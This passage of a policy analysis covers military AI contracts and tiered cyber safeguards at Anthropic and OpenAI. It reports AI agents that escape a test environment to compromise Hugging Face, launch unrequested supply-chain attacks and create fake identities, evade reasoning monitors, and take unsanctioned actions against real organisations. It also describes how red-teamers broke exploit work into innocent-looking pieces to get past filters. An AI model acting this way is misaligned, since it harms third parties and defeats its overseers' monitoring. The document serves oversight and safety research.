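The ban on refusals has probably been dropped too. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* mainly describe duties concerning accuracy, data protection and human oversight. Suppliers must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must give the government practical means to oversee and intervene in the model's work. The government can test the model for safety and other qualities and suspend its use at any time. The final clause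 still overrides suppliers' commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), so it would take precedence over a conflicting usage policy.

### The agreement in use

On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, which had attracted more than 1.7 million users. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports that the platform is meant for tasks such as planning, logistics and administration, and that officials do not intend to use its models for combat. Its popularity is therefore little evidence of how the February agreement works on classified networks. OpenAI and the Pentagon do not appear to have published how often the safety stack blocks classified requests, or how they resolve disputes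 over them.

OpenAI's stated limits on weapons have become more permissive. The July principles do not rule out helping to choose targets, but they require closer review of systems that do. They also do not require a person to decide on each action if people have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other limits. In a post introducing the principles, OpenAI called its February contract restrictions consistent with them and said it supports legislation on some of the highest-risk military uses. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the company as barring any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems".

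The two positions are hard to reconcile. If an OpenAI model in the cloud selected targets for an uncrewed aircraft within a target type, area and time set by a commander, that would break the red line as OpenAI stated it in February, but it could satisfy the July principles.

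## One cyber-capable model released with two levels of safeguards

The Pentagon could negotiate its own terms with OpenAI, but most organisations that defend computer networks have to take the access a developer offers. Their work is also hard to distinguish from an attack, because a hospital's security team trying to repair its software looks for the same flaws as a criminal trying to break in. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI decided that their newest models were too good at finding such flaws for everyone to have the same access, so they began to vary the safeguards by user.

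### The same weights in Fable and Mythos

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has extra safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is only for vetted people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, the two have identical weights. Any difference in what they will do therefore comes from the deployment system.

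Fable's cyber safeguard works in two stages:

1. A *probe* reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. The probe screens all traffic and passes on anything that seems related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines those conversations. The system combines its verdict with the probe's to decide whether to block.

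On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually gets a weaker answer instead of none, and false alarms do less harm. The fallback also limits what an attacker gains. The classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, so Anthropic considers Fable 5.1 no more useful for such work than Opus 4.8.

Fable is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. But a hospital that wants to check an old scanner whose maker has closed may not have the source code, and attackers can read the source code of open-source software.

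Anthropic's tests somewhat support drawing the line there, because the new model's advantage is mostly in exploiting flaws. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in open-source projects in 78.7% of trials, about the same as the less restricted Claude Opus 5 (79.4%). But it turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Letting the public use Fable to find flaws in source code therefore gives attackers little they could not already get from Opus 5.

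Mythos users still get a model that Anthropic has trained to refuse harmful requests. Without any filters or standing instructions, the shared model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests on many subjects, slightly fewer than Opus 5 (96.34%). It refused no benign requests. Anthropic also found that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Its training therefore favours helping, so preventing misuse depends more on the classifiers.

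### What Fable's filters block and miss

When Anthropic released the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, it said that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct blocks. Like the average for Constitutional Classifiers, it does not show how often the filters stopped security teams.

Fable 5.1 blocks defensive programming much less often than Fable 5, but still more often than Opus 5. Anthropic chose this wider safety margin because the new model is more capable, and expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work.

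The evidence about harmful work comes from outside testers under contract to Anthropic. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. It never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable alone, but it reported 11 possible breaches. One was a repair that the rules allow. In the other ten, the testers split the job into innocent-looking pieces without showing Fable the target or the purpose. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, and in all four a weaker model supplied the critical parts.

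This is the decomposition attack that Wybitul described, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time is poorly suited to stopping it. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own. That is plausible, but the testers would have to repeat the four attacks without Fable to confirm it.

Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to ask 200 questions, half harmful and half dual-use. It extracted useful information on two, both dual-use. These are good results for the filters, although a determined attacker would spend more than 74 hours.

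### Refusals that vetting did not lift

OpenAI has varied access through both filters and separately trained models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of its programme for approved defenders, which it introduced on 10 August. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen ordinary users' cyber requests. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to find and exploit flaws and to refuse less.

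OpenAI compared them on requests for advanced work, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Lifting the filters raised the share by only half a percentage point, because Sol itself refused almost everything the filters would have stopped. Only further training raised it substantially. Even vetted researchers with the earlier cyber model could not get more than two-fifths of these requests completed, and OpenAI says they complained of persistent refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

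The test was OpenAI's own and covered only the most sensitive work, so it would not show Blue's benefits for ordinary tasks, such as analysing malicious software or responding to an intrusion. It also measured only whether a model complied. One sample request was for a tool to bypass a Mac's password store and decrypt browser cookies, which a thief could use as well as a tester. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, so protection against thieves must come mainly from the checks on who may use the model.

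Anthropic's approach is simpler to run because the company can change a customer's filters without training or hosting another model. But a thief who copied Fable's weights would also have Mythos, because the filters are not in the weights. A thief who copied GPT-5.6 Sol would still have to remove its trained refusals, though FitzGerald and colleagues showed that this is possible with an open-weight model.

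### Who gets access

To join Daybreak, users must prove their identity, sign legal statements, accept limits on what they may do and let OpenAI monitor their work. Since 1 September, individual accounts have also needed a hardware security key, a small physical device used for logging in, so a stolen password alone is not enough to gain access. OpenAI also recommends that defenders run the models in isolated environments and state which systems and actions are authorised.

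Less is public about the records Anthropic's users must accept. Lushbinary's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* (2026), a software vendor's guide, mentions a 30-day data-retention requirement. Such a rule could be a problem for a firm that tests clients' networks, because its prompts may describe flaws the clients have not yet fixed.

Identity checks greatly reduce the number of attackers among users, but they are less effective against an approved user who turns dishonest or whose computer a criminal takes over. Monitoring approved users therefore still matters.

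In September 2026 both companies were still holding back their strongest cyber abilities from most approved defenders:

| Users | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5.1, with flagged requests going to Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards |
| Approved defenders | Opus 5 with looser cyber safeguards; Mythos 5.1 to follow | GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak; Astra to follow |
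| First users of the strongest model | A set of US organisations | A small group of "alpha testers" |

The entry for Mythos's first users comes from tbreak, a technology news site. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the selection is sound. OpenAI plans to widen access to Astra's cyber abilities through Daybreak Blue once it is satisfied with the model's calibration. It also regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to widen access quickly.

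Anthropic also offers Mythos's abilities without direct access to the model. Its product Claude Security, available to any Claude Enterprise customer, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, which people then review. Because the product restricts the task rather than the user, a small company can benefit without the vetting that direct access requires.

These schemes may keep the abilities from the general public for only a few months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent models with downloadable weights matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a model comparable to Mythos 5.1 or Astra could become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. Developers cannot enforce filters or identity checks on copies that other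 people run. The delay is still useful if defenders fix enough software in the meantime.

### How OpenAI guards Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber ability, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser build that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

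An outside tester, Irregular, also found a large increase. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* still concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

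OpenAI responded by strengthening both the trained constraint and the deployment system. On a set of jailbreak attempts for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. But attackers can try again, and if ten attempts were independent, at least one would get past Astra's training about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also runs classifiers as a second layer, and its staff look for misuse afterwards.

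OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that the surrounding system has identified as risky. The model has learned to act on information the system supplies, much as Google DeepMind's robot model learned to apply whatever load limit it was given.

Another monitor checks whether Astra is exceeding its instructions. It reads the model's reasoning and actions during a task and can stop the task. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then be able to review the action and continue. A task sent through OpenAI's programming interface stops without that option. OpenAI warns that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that have little to do with security.

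### What Astra does with the classifiers off

Vetting users does not prevent a model from exceeding a legitimate user's instructions. A bank may authorise an AI agent to attack the bank's own test network, but it does not want the agent to attack a supplier in the process.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation left their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it then used for customers would have prevented this. If so, the incident supports having an outer layer of safeguards and shows how heavily safety depended on that layer being switched on.

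OpenAI adapted the same evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none, which suggested that training had largely solved the problem.

AISI then found the opposite ranking in a different test. It ran a pre-release version of Astra in simulations with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for an attack, and the targets were outside the task's scope. Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

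Both results can be right. OpenAI had concentrated on the kind of failure that caused the July incident, and Astra may have learned to avoid that kind without learning to respect limits in general. Astra is also better at cyberattacks than Sol, so part of the increase may come from attempts that Sol would have failed to complete. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on the weights alone. A week after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a clarification that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

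*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement. The findings, which included cases in which Astra created fake identities, did appear in OpenAI's system card, where a careful customer could find them.

AISI designed the scenarios to reveal this behaviour, and ordinary users have the classifiers on, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of what customers will experience. The figure matters most for approved defenders, because programmes like Daybreak Blue remove cyber filters for them. With those filters off, the main protections left are the model's training and OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions, which covers all of Astra's outside work that uses tools.

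Anthropic's models have the same problem. In July, AISI tested seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs, with some safety filters disabled. In ten of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions that went beyond the simulation and involved real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. OpenAI says one of Sol's attempts exposed a server to the public internet, but that the setup did not work. AISI's security monitoring revealed the activity only after the agents had acted.

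Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks. In a similar Anthropic test, Mythos 5.1 completed covert tasks without detection in 22% of attempts with its reasoning switched off and 13.9% with it on. The researchers asked for this behaviour, so the tests measure ability rather than inclination, but they show that the outer layer depends partly on the model not trying to defeat it.

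### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In late September it shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

By then OpenAI had classifiers, a monitor that could stop tasks and a programme for vetting users. Its decision to wait, rather than release the model and rely on these safeguards, suggests that it did not consider them sufficient to catch unauthorised actions. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid another embarrassing incident, but that would imply doubt about the safeguards too. On 1 September it had written that its monitors "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable.

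A monitor that misses 1% of unauthorised actions will miss ten times as many if the model attempts ten times as many. OpenAI could make the monitor stricter, but it would then interrupt more legitimate jobs. Better training reduces both the attempts and the interruptions. Vetting users cannot do this, because a model can exceed its instructions even when the user is trustworthy.
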